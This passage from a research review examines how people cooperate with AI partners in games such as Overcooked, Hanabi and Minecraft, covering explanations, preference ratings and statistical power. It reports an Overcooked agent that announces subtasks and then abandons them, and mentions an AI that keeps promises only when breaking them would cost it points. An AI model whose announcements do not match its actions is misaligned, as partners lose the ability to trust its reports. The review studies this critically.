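Mayer and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States and analyzed data from 287. Each participant had to show that they understood the rules, then played with two of five agents. They played two three-minute rounds with each agent, one at low density (at most 5 targets present at a time) and one at high density (at most 15). After each pair of rounds, participants rated both agents and chose the one they preferred.

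All five agents use the same planner. It examines every possible sequence of up to three targets and picks the most valuable one, giving later targets somewhat less weight. It changes its plan only if a new one is at least 20 percent better, because people in pilot studies found the AI erratic with a lower threshold. The agents differ in how much they take the human into account. The last two columns show how often participants preferred each agent to the other one they had played with.

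| Agent | How it chooses targets | Preferred, low density | Preferred, high density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Follows the best plan for itself and ignores the human's choices | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves out any target the human is about to intercept | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the area away from the human | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits about as long between targets as the human does | 50% | 54% |
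| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent collected the most points for itself at both densities, and participants scored least when they played with it. At the low density, it also produced the highest joint score (the sum of both players' points), closely followed by Omit. At the high density, Omit's joint score was slightly but not significantly higher. An agent that left the human's targets alone therefore reduced the team's score little or not at all, and people liked it far more.

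To find out what drove these preferences, Mayer and colleagues used a statistical model in which the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y depend on the differences between the two rounds:

log(P(X) / P(Y)) = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Here X₁ and Y₁ are the values of one feature, such as the human's score, in the rounds with X and Y, and β₁ is that feature's weight. Score inequality, the absolute gap between the human's score and the AI's, had a negative weight at both densities, so participants tended to prefer the agent whose score was closer to their own. The evidence for this was moderate at the low density and very strong at the high density. Being behind the AI seemed to put people off more than being ahead of it. At the low density, participants also disliked agents that intercepted targets the participants had marked first.

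Mayer and colleagues interpret this as inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. The evidence is correlational, because they did not vary the score gap independently of the agents' behavior. An agent that takes the participant's targets widens the gap and gets in the participant's way. The researchers slowed the Delay agent down to narrow the gap, which partially tests their interpretation, but participants preferred it in only about half of its pairings.

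Some participants described an agent as competing with them, although the goal was shared and their pay was fixed. The score panel may also have contributed to this reaction, since it showed everyone both individual scores. The study can't show whether people would have minded the gap in scores without the panel, because it had no second group that saw only the team score. In a game with divergent goals, the same reaction could lead people to turn down a deal that benefits both sides because the AI would benefit more.

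### Adding the player's own goals to a team game

Players can also have aims that the official score leaves out. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this in Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The players named a high "most valuable player" score, which rates individual performance, more often than any other goal, including winning. They also wanted highlight moments, resources for their own character and a part in the team's fights.

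Gao and colleagues then retrained an existing agent, which earlier training had rewarded for winning, to help with these goals as well. Simply adding the human's rewards to the agent's own worked badly. In simulations with a model of a human player, this agent followed its partner around for the whole game, and the team won much less often. The agent was getting credit for things the human would have achieved anyway. So Gao and colleagues first estimated V(s), how well the human could expect to do from situation s alongside the original agent, and then rewarded only the gain from the new agent's action a:

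gain = (the human's expected return after action a in situation s) − V(s)

Only actions with a positive gain counted as help.

The same 30 people then played with each agent, teaming up with four copies of it against a fixed opposing team. Half were among the top 1 percent of players and half in the top 30 percent. With the new agent, the average individual performance score rose from 8.9 to 10.3 in the stronger group and from 7.4 to 9.1 in the weaker one. Participants also rated the new agent higher, but the share of games won fell from 52 to 46.7 percent in the stronger group and from 34 to 30 percent in the weaker one.

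The new agent would rank lower on win rate alone, but its drop of four or five points may be due to chance. Each participant played 20 matches, and if these were split evenly between the agents, each group played 150 matches with each agent, which is too few to tell. The simulations, with 10,000 games per agent, also found a slight drop, which makes it more likely that the trade-off is real.

In this study, the human and the AI shared the goal of winning, but the human also had other goals that could interfere with it. The study measured actual play, but the agents gave no explanations. It shows that a participant's goals may differ from the ones the researcher assigned, which is another reason a person might understand an AI's advice and still ignore it.

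### The same score from different kinds of play

Even when both players want the same result, the score doesn't show how they achieved it. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of cooperation in Overcooked based on the players' actions. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it can happen and the facts it makes true or false. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking it up requires that fact to be true. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs.

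Players could raise this count by passing an onion back and forth, so Biswas and colleagues count only constructive interdependencies, which meet two further conditions. The object must end up as part of the goal, as when the onion goes into a soup the team serves. The exchange also must not be a loop, meaning the giver can't get the object back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before.

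In the main human study, 31 students played with four kinds of trained agent in two kitchens, sharing a score with the agent in both. One kitchen separated the players so that neither could make soup alone. In the other, each player could do everything, though passing onions across the counter saved walking. The task score rose with the number of constructive interdependencies in the kitchen that required cooperation (r = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the two were only weakly related in the kitchen where cooperation was optional (r = 0.19).

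In the divided kitchen, constructive handovers and score both largely count soups, so the strong correlation between them is less informative than it looks. Each soup needs three onions and a dish, all of which have to cross the counter. For all four agents, the averages work out at about one constructive handover for every 5 points, or four for a soup worth the usual 20 points.

The open kitchen result is more useful. The pairs with the highest average score there, 76 points, made fewer than two constructive handovers per game. Participants often tried to start one, for example by leaving an onion on the counter, but the agents failed to respond to 70 to 98 percent of these attempts. A researcher who looked only at the score would have missed this. Still, few handovers do not necessarily mean bad teamwork, because two cooks who work separately and stay out of each other's way may have divided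 the work sensibly.

Biswas and colleagues define the measure for a single shared reward. When goals diverge, a researcher would need to count handovers separately by whose goal they served. If the human passed the AI ten tomatoes for its soup and got one onion back, a single total would show eleven acts of cooperation without showing that the human gave nearly all the help.

### When people prefer the partner that scores no better

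The Hanabi studies compare the score with what participants thought of their partner. In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards in numerical order and share a single score. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about color or number.

In the 2021 study, 29 people played with two agents without knowing which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play was trained with a reinforcement learning method meant to help it work with unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot and found it more trustworthy and easier to understand. The three people who reached 24 out of 25 points with Other-Play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play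 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 2025 study used eight kinds of agent and 241 participants, each of whom played with two. The average team score was only weakly correlated with participants' ratings of teamwork (r = 0.35). Excluding an agent that moved at random, which almost everyone rated badly, lowered the correlation to 0.20. The score therefore accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings with that agent included and 4 percent without it. Chance may partly explain the weak correlation, because the order of the cards in Hanabi adds noise to the scores and the analysis used only three games per partner.

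Participants could also click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the clicks made after the AI played a card, 43 percent were for cards that would not fit, and that the AI could have ruled out using the information it already had. One obvious mistake may affect a person's opinion of a partner more than several points on the final score.

Participants' preference for SmartBot over Other-Play in the 2021 study did not fully carry over to the 2025 study. In 2025, the two agents received similar teamwork ratings, and some of the highest ratings went to other agents trained by reinforcement learning. Differences in participants' experience may explain this. Most participants in 2021 considered themselves experienced players, and these players disliked Other-Play, while novices rated both agents about the same. In both studies, scores were a poor guide to what people thought of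 an AI partner.

### Scales for workload, fluency and cooperation

Subjective measures capture things that a score leaves out, but researchers have to interpret them with the same care. The NASA Task Load Index is a standard workload questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. A low workload isn't always a good sign. Participants in the 2021 Hanabi study were split on which agent had caused more mental workload, and comments suggested that some found Other-Play less demanding because they had given up trying to work with it.

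Fluency is how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. Both Hanabi studies took most of their questions from a set by the roboticist Guy Hoffman, which covers teamwork, trust and whether the person understands the partner's intentions. Researchers can also measure fluency without asking people questions, for example by timing how long one partner is idle.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two newer questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers the partner's behavior in a single interaction, including whether the partner was predictable, responded to guidance and made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the pair felt like a team and what the person and the AI each contributed. Both use ratings from 1 to 6.

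Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with a person and two agents, 182 checked facts with chatbots, and 133 drivers rated a route planner for electric cars using only the cooperativity scale. Both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones. One chatbot version corrected errors as the user wanted but also simplified the text, which the user did not want. Its behavior thus conflicted with the user's goal, although the chatbot had no score of its own.

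The scales need careful interpretation in games with divergent goals. An AI that announces "I score for crates and not for people" should get a high rating for making its aims clear, even if it never helps anyone. The teaming scale rests on a theory in which partners put aside personal goals that interfere with a shared one, so a low rating in a mixed-motive game may be accurate. An explanation that lowered the rating might have helped the player judge the AI correctly. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it, which is a reason to measure behavior as well.

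### How many participants a study needs

A study can use the right score and questionnaire and still have too few participants to detect an effect. Researchers often express effect size as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and an explanation raises the average by 5, then d = 0.5. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists.

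For two separate groups of equal size, the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the number of participants needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must exceed to be significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin the true difference needs for 80 percent of studies to find a significant result. Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 64 people per group, a large effect of 0.8 takes 25, and a small one of 0.2 takes 400.

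With only 20 people per group, a study has about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If such a study finds a difference of 0.2, the result is not significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The explanation may therefore have done some harm, had no effect or helped a lot. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find, because with 20 people per group only an observed difference above about 0.6 counts as significant.

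A study needs fewer people if every participant plays under both conditions, because each person's scores can be compared with their own. It needs about 16(1 − r)/d² people, where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. With r = 0.5, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 32 people. The 2021 Hanabi study had 29, so by this rough calculation it could reliably detect only score differences of about half a standard deviation or more. It is good evidence that people preferred SmartBot, but much weaker evidence that the two agents played equally well.

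The same caution applies to Mayer and colleagues' conclusion, in the target-interception study, that neither the human's score nor the AI's drove people's preferences. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They count a value above 3 as at least moderate evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 as at least moderate evidence against one. The values for the two scores lay between 0.8 and 1.4, so the data barely favored either answer.

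Testing whether explanations work differently under shared and divergent goals requires even more people. The study needs four groups, with and without the explanation under each kind of goal. Because it compares the explanation's effect under one kind of goal with its effect under the other, each group needs twice as many people, about 32/d². If the two effects differ by 0.5, the study needs 128 people in each group, or 512 in all.

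## Do explanations of the AI's current task help when the goal is shared?

The human and the AI share the result in all five experiments in this section, so these studies serve as a baseline for mixed-motive games. If a message about the AI's current task fails to help even here, a similar failure in a mixed-motive game need not be caused by conflicting goals. All five experiments measured play with the AI, and one also had a separate part that measured only understanding.

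### Adding a reason to an announcement

*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 16 people each played Blocks World for Teams with an AI partner. Each pair had to deliver six colored blocks in a fixed order as fast as possible. The players could not see each other, but they could send messages, and a status bar showed which blocks the team still needed. The study first appeared in a four-page paper, *Explanation and Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (2011).

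The AI checked rooms until it had located a needed block, then went to deliver it. It skipped any room the participant announced by message, and moved on to the next color when the participant announced a delivery.

In both conditions, the AI reported what it saw and what it was doing, for example "I'm going to Room C1". In the explanation condition, it also gave the goal of the action, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". The study therefore compared status explanations with and without a reason, and had no condition in which the AI was silent.

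Each participant played once under each condition. The average time was 596 seconds with the reasons and 593 seconds without them (p = 0.95). Reasons may still affect completion time, because times varied by about 100 seconds from person to person and there were only 16 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends roughly a minute in each direction, or a tenth of the total time.

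Participants did prefer the longer messages. Ten of the 16 thought the AI told them too little when it left out the reasons, and only one thought so when it included them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they knew what the AI was doing at 6.1 with reasons and 5.1 without (p = 0.030). Their ratings of how well they understood why it behaved as it did hardly changed (5.9 with reasons and 5.7 without), even though the longer messages added only reasons. The significant difference was in one of seven ratings, so it may be due to chance.

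Harbers and colleagues were also surprised that participants' ratings of how well they, the AI or the team had played tended to correlate negatively with actual performance, with three correlations at about −0.5. But they measured performance by completion time, where lower is better. If they calculated the correlations from the times in seconds, the negative sign means that people who finished faster gave higher ratings, as one would hope.

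Harbers and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the equal times. Participants may have lost time reading the explanations and gained it back through better coordination. Several said they had assumed from the start that the AI would cooperate, so they had little to learn from its reasons. Some mixed up colors such as yellow and light green, and luck in finding blocks also added noise. The task may also have been so simple that the AI's actions revealed its goals. The researchers suggest a test with a less capable partner, such as a colorblind one, whose behavior would be harder to guess.

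### Opposite effects on faster and slower players

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. A participant and an AI had to complete a four-level, 89-piece house in Minecraft as quickly as possible. Only the participant could build, while the AI chopped wood, mined stone, crafted some items and left its surplus in a shared chest.

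The AI followed two small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in an answer. One tree guessed what the human was doing, and the other used that guess to choose the AI's next action. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays:

- no explanation;
- a status explanation, which gave the current result of the AI's rules as a short phrase, such as the resource it was collecting;
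- the full decision tree, with the active branch highlighted.

Under all three, participants could also see the game from the AI's point of view.

The first study measured only understanding. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, and the game stopped every two minutes for questions. Neither explanation helped them with facts about the current situation, such as what the AI was doing, perhaps because they could already see its view. Both explanations helped them understand how the AI made decisions, and the tree helped more than the status phrase, according to Paleja and colleagues' supplement. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the AI would do next.

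The second study tested whether better understanding led directly to better teamwork, in which case the tree should have produced the fastest teams. Its 30 participants were aged 18 to 23 and had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone, then three times with the AI, using each display once in random order. The researchers told them they would work with three different AIs, but all three ran the same program.

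After collecting the data, Paleja and colleagues noticed that the solo building times fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly faster with the status explanation than with no explanation, and also faster than with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Experts who saw both the AI's choice of action and its guess about their own actions were slower than those who saw only the choice.

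The researchers think that reading the display takes attention, and that experts gain too little from it to make up for this. This is plausible, but the workload questionnaire, which might have detected the extra demand, showed no significant difference between displays. The researchers also split the participants into experts and novices after the fact, and with groups of 13 and 17 people, the true effects may well be smaller than the observed ones. Beginners could not take part, so even the "novices" had some experience.

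Experts and novices both tended to rate the AI as more intelligent, and the working relationship as better, with the decision tree than with no explanation. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the tree, although it made neither group faster.

### More trust without a better score

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found a similar gap between ratings and results in Overcooked. They gave half of their 60 participants a display of the AI's intentions at three levels: the overall goal, the current step towards it and the movement itself. The other half saw only the kitchen and the list of recipes. Everyone played five blocks of ten 50-second games with an AI character controlled by a simple planning program.

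The display had no significant effect on the team's score (p = 0.370), and average scores were slightly lower with it. People who saw the display trusted the AI more (p = 0.028) and rated its contribution to the team higher (p = 0.019). They also rated fluency higher, but the difference fell just short of significance, and ratings of the working alliance did not differ. Because these are four tests on the same people, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the results meets that threshold. The study is therefore moderate evidence that stated intentions raise trust.

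The extra trust may not have been deserved. Across participants, scores were higher when the human took more actions and lower when the AI did a larger share of the work. Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that people in these kitchens did better by acting on their own than trying to coordinate with the AI. The intentions display raised people's estimates of the AI's contribution more than it raised the measured contribution, so people credited the AI with work it had not done.

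Participants with the display also pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046), while the number of useful actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, stayed about the same. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, because people who know where the AI is going can avoid wasted steps. But these participants did not deliver more soups, and some may have pressed fewer keys because they stood still while they read the display or let the AI pass.

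### Arrows for the next three moves

The clearest improvement in joint performance comes from a display generated by a program separate from the AI. An AI trained by reinforcement learning chooses one move at a time and may have no plan to report. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second program to predict the AI's moves. It learned from recordings of the AI playing with copies of itself and with other agents of varying skill. During a game, it used the last ten time steps to predict the AI's next three moves, which appeared on the participant's screen as fading arrows in the kitchen.

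The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw these predictions, random predictions or no predictions. The random predictions were a control for any benefit from merely seeing arrows. Each participant played 80-second games in five kitchens with two AIs, one of which had learned only by playing with itself and tended to ignore its partner.

Teams scored significantly higher with the trained predictor in four of the five kitchens, with both AIs. Random arrows brought no such improvement. Each person played each kitchen once with each AI, so nobody is counted twice in any comparison. With around 29 people per group, a difference between two groups is significant only if it exceeds about half a standard deviation, so the measured gains were fairly large.

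In the fifth kitchen, Clear Division, the predictions made no difference. Most teams had one player fill the pots at the top while the other served the soup, so their paths hardly crossed and the participant didn't need to know where the AI was going next. In the other kitchens, the AI often had two reasonable routes, and a participant who guessed wrong would block it.

In games with people, the predictor got between 60 and 87 percent of the AI's moves right, depending on the kitchen and the AI. The game ran at five steps per second, so a three-move forecast covered only 0.6 seconds. Such a short forecast could clearly help players avoid a collision. Wang and colleagues believe that it also helped players divide the work, but to do that, players would have to infer the AI's destination from its first few steps.

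Participants with accurate arrows rated their ability to anticipate the AI higher than the other two groups did. Their teams also scored higher than teams without arrows, but they did not rate the teamwork as significantly more efficient than participants without arrows did. Le Guillou's participants, by contrast, had higher trust but scored no better.

### Messages taken from the AI's own choices

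Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, did not need a separate predictor because they chose an AI that already selects its tasks in terms people can understand. In the upper of its two layers, a manager policy, π_H(z | o), chooses a subtask z from the AI's observation o. In the lower layer, a worker policy, π_W(a | o, z), chooses each move a to carry it out. The manager has 12 options, including one for waiting or an unknown task. Others include picking up an onion from the dispenser, putting it in the pot and serving the soup.

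A status explanation can therefore report exactly what the manager has selected. But the manager makes a new selection at every time step, ten times a second. When the researchers showed all of these selections to eight students in a pilot study, the students could not keep up. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited the messages to four situations:

- Blocking: the human stands on the tile the AI is heading for, or within one tile of its path. The message might be "Excuse me, I want to" followed by the subtask.
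- Critical path: the AI selects a subtask that the team needs for progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup.
- Distance: the AI has walked a set number of tiles since its last message.
- Subtask change: the manager has switched to a new subtask, which the AI announces with "Now I'll" and the name of the subtask.

After each message, the AI stayed silent for at least six seconds whatever happened, which allows at most 14 messages in an 80-second game.

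The 38 participants played four such games in a kitchen with a large counter in the middle. Fourteen got no messages, 14 read them in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same wording in a synthetic voice. On average, participants rated their familiarity with video games 8.1 out of 10.

The average score was 125 points without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.136). The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A delivered soup is worth 20 points, so explanations may have lowered the team's score by more than one soup per game, and they are unlikely to have raised it by even a quarter of a soup.

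The text and audio groups scored almost the same, 113 and 116 points. Fernandes and Sardinha had expected speech to be less demanding because the player can keep looking at the kitchen, but the workload ratings did not differ significantly either. The groups had 14 and 10 people, so the study could have missed any difference that was not very large.

But the text explanations were easier to miss than the audio ones. Several participants in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until late in the experiment. One had been watching the middle of the screen and noticed them only in the last game. Nobody in the audio group reported missing the messages.

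### An AI that announces a subtask and then drops it

The audio group also rated its bond with the AI lower. The bond scale, part of a questionnaire on the working alliance, measures the personal connection between the partners. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with audio. The three groups differed significantly even after correcting for the 13 scales tested (p = 0.003, against a threshold of 0.0038).

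Fernandes and Sardinha trace this to announcements that the AI did not carry out. Suppose the AI says "I'll put the onion in the pot" and the participant steps back to make room. That step changes the situation, and when the manager makes its next selection a tenth of a second later, it may choose to leave the onion on the counter. The message was accurate when the participant heard it, but it described a single selection, not a plan. The six-second silence makes this worse because the manager selects about 60 more times before the AI can send a correction.

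One participant in the text group said that in the last two games the AI "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C", and began to watch its movements instead of relying on its messages. A participant in the audio group had expected to synchronize better with the AI over time, but felt that it got in the way more with every game. Fernandes and Sardinha argue that spoken messages make the AI seem like a partner who makes commitments, and that people who hear every message can't miss the broken commitments.

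A shared reward does not make an AI's announcements reliable. The Overcooked AI shares its partner's reward and has no reason to deceive, but its program does not make it finish a task it has announced. In Rescue or Collect, by contrast, the AI keeps a promise that its partner believes whenever breaking the promise would lower its score.

In Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft study, by contrast, the AI chose a new action only after completing the current one, according to the supplement, so a status phrase generally stayed true until the action was done. Participants felt closer to the AI when it gave status explanations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Minecraft messages were written, and written messages did not significantly lower the bond in Overcooked either.

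An unpleasant voice could also have lowered the bond ratings, because the voice came from each participant's own browser and varied in quality. The audio group also had only ten people. Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant differences on any of these subjective scales in their extended abstract, published at a conference in May 2026. The bond result appears only in the full paper, which analyzes the same 38 people, so it needs replication.

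If broken announcements are the problem, the AI could keep to each subtask for longer, as Fernandes and Sardinha recommend. Mayer and colleagues did something similar in their target-interception game, where the AI switched plans only for an improvement of at least 20 percent. But an AI that sticks to its plan reacts more slowly when the human does something unexpected. A simpler change would be to let the AI tell the human when it drops an announced subtask. Researchers could also record how many announcements the AI fulfils and check whether people who heard more broken ones gave lower ratings.

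### Did the explanations speed up learning?

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations helped people adapt to the AI faster, although they did not raise the average score. Scores rose by 4.6 points per game in the control group, 8.0 in the text group and 11.2 in the audio group. The difference between the control group and the two explanation groups combined was not significant (p = 0.087).

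The result also depends on small choices in the analysis. The extended abstract reports a slope of 5.4 points for the control group and a p-value of 0.158. The reported statistics imply that this version left out one person, and the numbers fit a control participant whose score fell by 6 points per game. Including or excluding one player changes the p-value by a factor of nearly two.

Even if the difference in slopes is real, it may not reflect faster learning. A straight line fitted to four games passes through the average score halfway between the second and the third, so

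fitted score in the first game = average score − 1.5 × slope

and the fitted score in the fourth game is the average plus the same amount. The table applies this to the published averages.

| Group | Average score | Slope per game | Fitted first game | Fitted fourth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 125 | 4.6 | 118 | 132 |
| Text | 113 | 8.0 | 101 | 125 |
| Audio | 116 | 11.2 | 99 | 133 |

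The explanation groups started 17 to 19 points behind, almost the value of one soup. By the fourth game the audio group had caught up, but the text group was still 7 points behind. Both groups' slopes are steeper because they started lower. If explanations sped up learning, one would expect all the groups to start level and the explanation groups to pull ahead.

The messages may have distracted people in the first game and bothered them less once they got used to them. In that case, explanations temporarily hurt performance, and the steep slope reflects people's recovery. The groups may also have differed by chance from the start, since each had only 10 to 14 people. The text group's results suggest chance, because it began about as low as the audio group even though several of its members had not yet noticed any messages. People who started with lower scores would then have had more room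 to improve, particularly if the speed of the kitchen limits how many soups anyone can make.

Two extra games, played by everyone without messages, would help to separate these possibilities. One at the beginning would show whether the groups started at the same level. One at the end would show whether people who had received explanations understood the AI better or had only got used to its messages. Le Guillou and colleagues' design also suits this question better, because each person played 50 games, so a learning effect would appear as a gap between the groups that changes from block to block.

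### Why a similar message helps in one game and not in another

These studies differ in what participants already knew and in what they could do with the explanation.

| Study | What participants had without the explanation | What they could do with it | Effect on joint performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | Messages about the AI's actions and findings | Little, since the AI already avoided duplicate work | No significant difference |
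| Paleja and colleagues | The AI's view of the game | Plan which materials to gather themselves | Novices faster with status messages, experts slower with explanations |
| Le Guillou and colleagues | A view of the whole kitchen | Adapt to a partner that added little | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues | A view of the whole kitchen | Choose a free path | Higher scores in four of five kitchens |
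| Fernandes and Sardinha | A view of the whole kitchen | Step aside, unless the AI switched subtasks | No significant difference |

A message is redundant if the participant could have worked out what it says anyway. Someone who sees the AI carry an onion towards a pot with two onions in it learns nothing from "I'll put the onion in the pot". The routes in Wang's kitchens were harder to guess, because the same AI might take the short route or a longer one to avoid the participant, and the two AIs made different choices in similar situations.

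Even new information is useless if it doesn't change what the participant should do. One of Fernandes and Sardinha's participants wanted the AI to say "Get out the way" instead of "I'm trying to serve a plate". "I'm trying to serve a plate" describes only the AI's task, so the participant has to work out that they are in its path and where to move. An arrow across the participant's tile makes this much easier to see. In Minecraft, a novice who reads that the AI is chopping birch wood can mine stone instead.

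Redundancy may also explain the effect of expertise. A skilled player is more likely to have already guessed what the AI will do, so the message adds less but still takes time to read. Fernandes and Sardinha mention an earlier experiment in which a person secretly played the AI, and frequent messages became distracting once the partners had settled into a routine. They see the lower scores in their own study as consistent with the slower experts in Minecraft. But Paleja and colleagues measured skill by how fast people built the same house, whereas Fernandes and Sardinha asked about experience with video games in general. Almost all their participants were gamers, so the study has no novice group to compare them with.

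Explanations are harder to read under time pressure. The two Overcooked studies that found no benefit ran at ten steps per second, and Wang and colleagues deliberately ran theirs at half that speed to give participants more time to respond. The characters in Blocks World for Teams also move slowly so that players have time to communicate, but Harbers and colleagues note that several things often have to happen at once when a player enters a room. One alternative is to explain after the game, which takes no attention away from play but comes too late to prevent a collision in that game. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a Minecraft testbed with a tool for reviewing a mission once it is over.

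We can't attribute Wang and colleagues' better results to speed alone, because their study also used different kitchens, AIs and forms of explanation from the other two. Testing the same arrows at ten steps per second, or written subtasks at five, would show how much of the benefit depends on players having time to use the explanations.

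## Does it help to show what each side believes about the other's goal?

A status message shows a participant what the AI is doing, but not whether the AI has understood what the participant is doing. An AI that has guessed its partner's goal wrongly can report every step accurately and still head for the wrong place. Some researchers have therefore shown people what the AI believes their goal is, and others have built AIs that account for what people believe about the AI. In all the games below, both players gain from the same result, but at least one does not know what the other is aiming for.

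### The worker and the fetcher

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, used a small grid game to test a display of the AI's belief. The participant plays a worker who walks to one of four numbered stations. The AI plays a fetcher, which has to collect the right tool from a colored toolbox and bring it to the worker's station. Only the participant knows which station is the goal. The two share a score, the number of steps until the fetcher joins the worker there, and lower is better, so neither gains from keeping the goal secret.

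The fetcher's belief is a set of four probabilities, one for each station. Whenever the worker moves away from a station, the program multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four so they add up to 1. Once a station's probability exceeds 0.95, the fetcher treats that station as the goal. While several stations tie for the highest probability, the fetcher makes any move that suits all of them, and waits if there is none.

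Suppose the worker is heading for station 1, and all four stations start at 0.25.

| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Station 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a move away from 3 and 4 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| After a move away from 2, 3 and 4 | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| After another move away from 2, 3 and 4 | 0.997 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

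After seeing two of the worker's moves, the fetcher is just short of committing and needs to see a third. If the worker's first move had led away from all three other stations, the fetcher's probability for station 1 would have reached 0.870 after that move and 0.993 after a second such move. So a participant can save the fetcher time by choosing a path that rules out the other stations early.

Amitai and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three versions of the game. One group never saw the fetcher's belief. A second always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and a third could see this by clicking a button. Everyone played four layouts of increasing difficulty, three times each. The researchers recruited 313 people and kept 279 after removing incomplete data, failed attention checks and outliers.

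The display made almost no difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965) or the time taken (p = 0.928). Ratings of satisfaction (p = 0.11) and workload (p = 0.235) did not differ significantly either. In the group with the button, people who used it more often did not score better and were not more satisfied.

This null result is much firmer than the one Harbers and colleagues got from 16 people. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 93 members, and the published statistics imply that no two groups differed in their average number of steps by more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval for each difference is about 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The display may have had a small effect on performance, but an effect of half a standard deviation is very unlikely.

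Participants' written comments, however, differed by group. Of those who never saw the belief, 36 percent found the fetcher's behavior confusing, and 40 percent called it random or inefficient. Of those who always saw the belief, half explained that the fetcher was waiting until it was more certain, and 49 percent mentioned trying to influence it. In the group with the button, 50 percent described working by trial and error, and 45 percent still complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

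These percentages are weak evidence. ChatGPT-4o first coded the comments, and Amitai then reviewed its analysis. The prompt asked the model for differences between the groups, which made it likely to find some, and the researchers report no independent second coding. According to the paper's subtitle, sharing beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception, Not Performance". Only the comments support the claim about perception, since the satisfaction ratings did not differ.

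Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have overloaded people at critical moments, but too briefly to show up in the workload ratings. Participants may also have had little to learn from the display. The fetcher's belief depends only on the worker's own moves, and about 65 percent of participants noticed that the fetcher responded to the direction they walked in. All participants could also watch where the fetcher went, and three attempts at each layout gave them time to find a good path by trial and error.

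### An AI that allows for what people infer about it

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) studies a grid game in which each player can reach one star and one triangle. Both players earn points if they end up at the same shape, and neither earns anything if they choose different shapes or collide. They can see each other move but can't send messages. The players share a reward and lack only knowledge of each other's plans, so "intention" here means the shape a player is heading for, not a separate interest.

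Yu and colleagues ran three main experiments with paid online workers. In the first, 190 people played with an AI after being told which shape to aim for. The researchers used recordings of these games to train a program that predicts people's moves. It was right 79 percent of the time for people who were not in the training data, compared with 45 percent for a program based on the assumption that everyone takes the shortest path.

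The second experiment measured only understanding. Three hundred people watched four to eight moves and guessed which of two shapes a player was heading for. When the AI took the shortest path or imitated human players, the participants guessed correctly only 55 to 60 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

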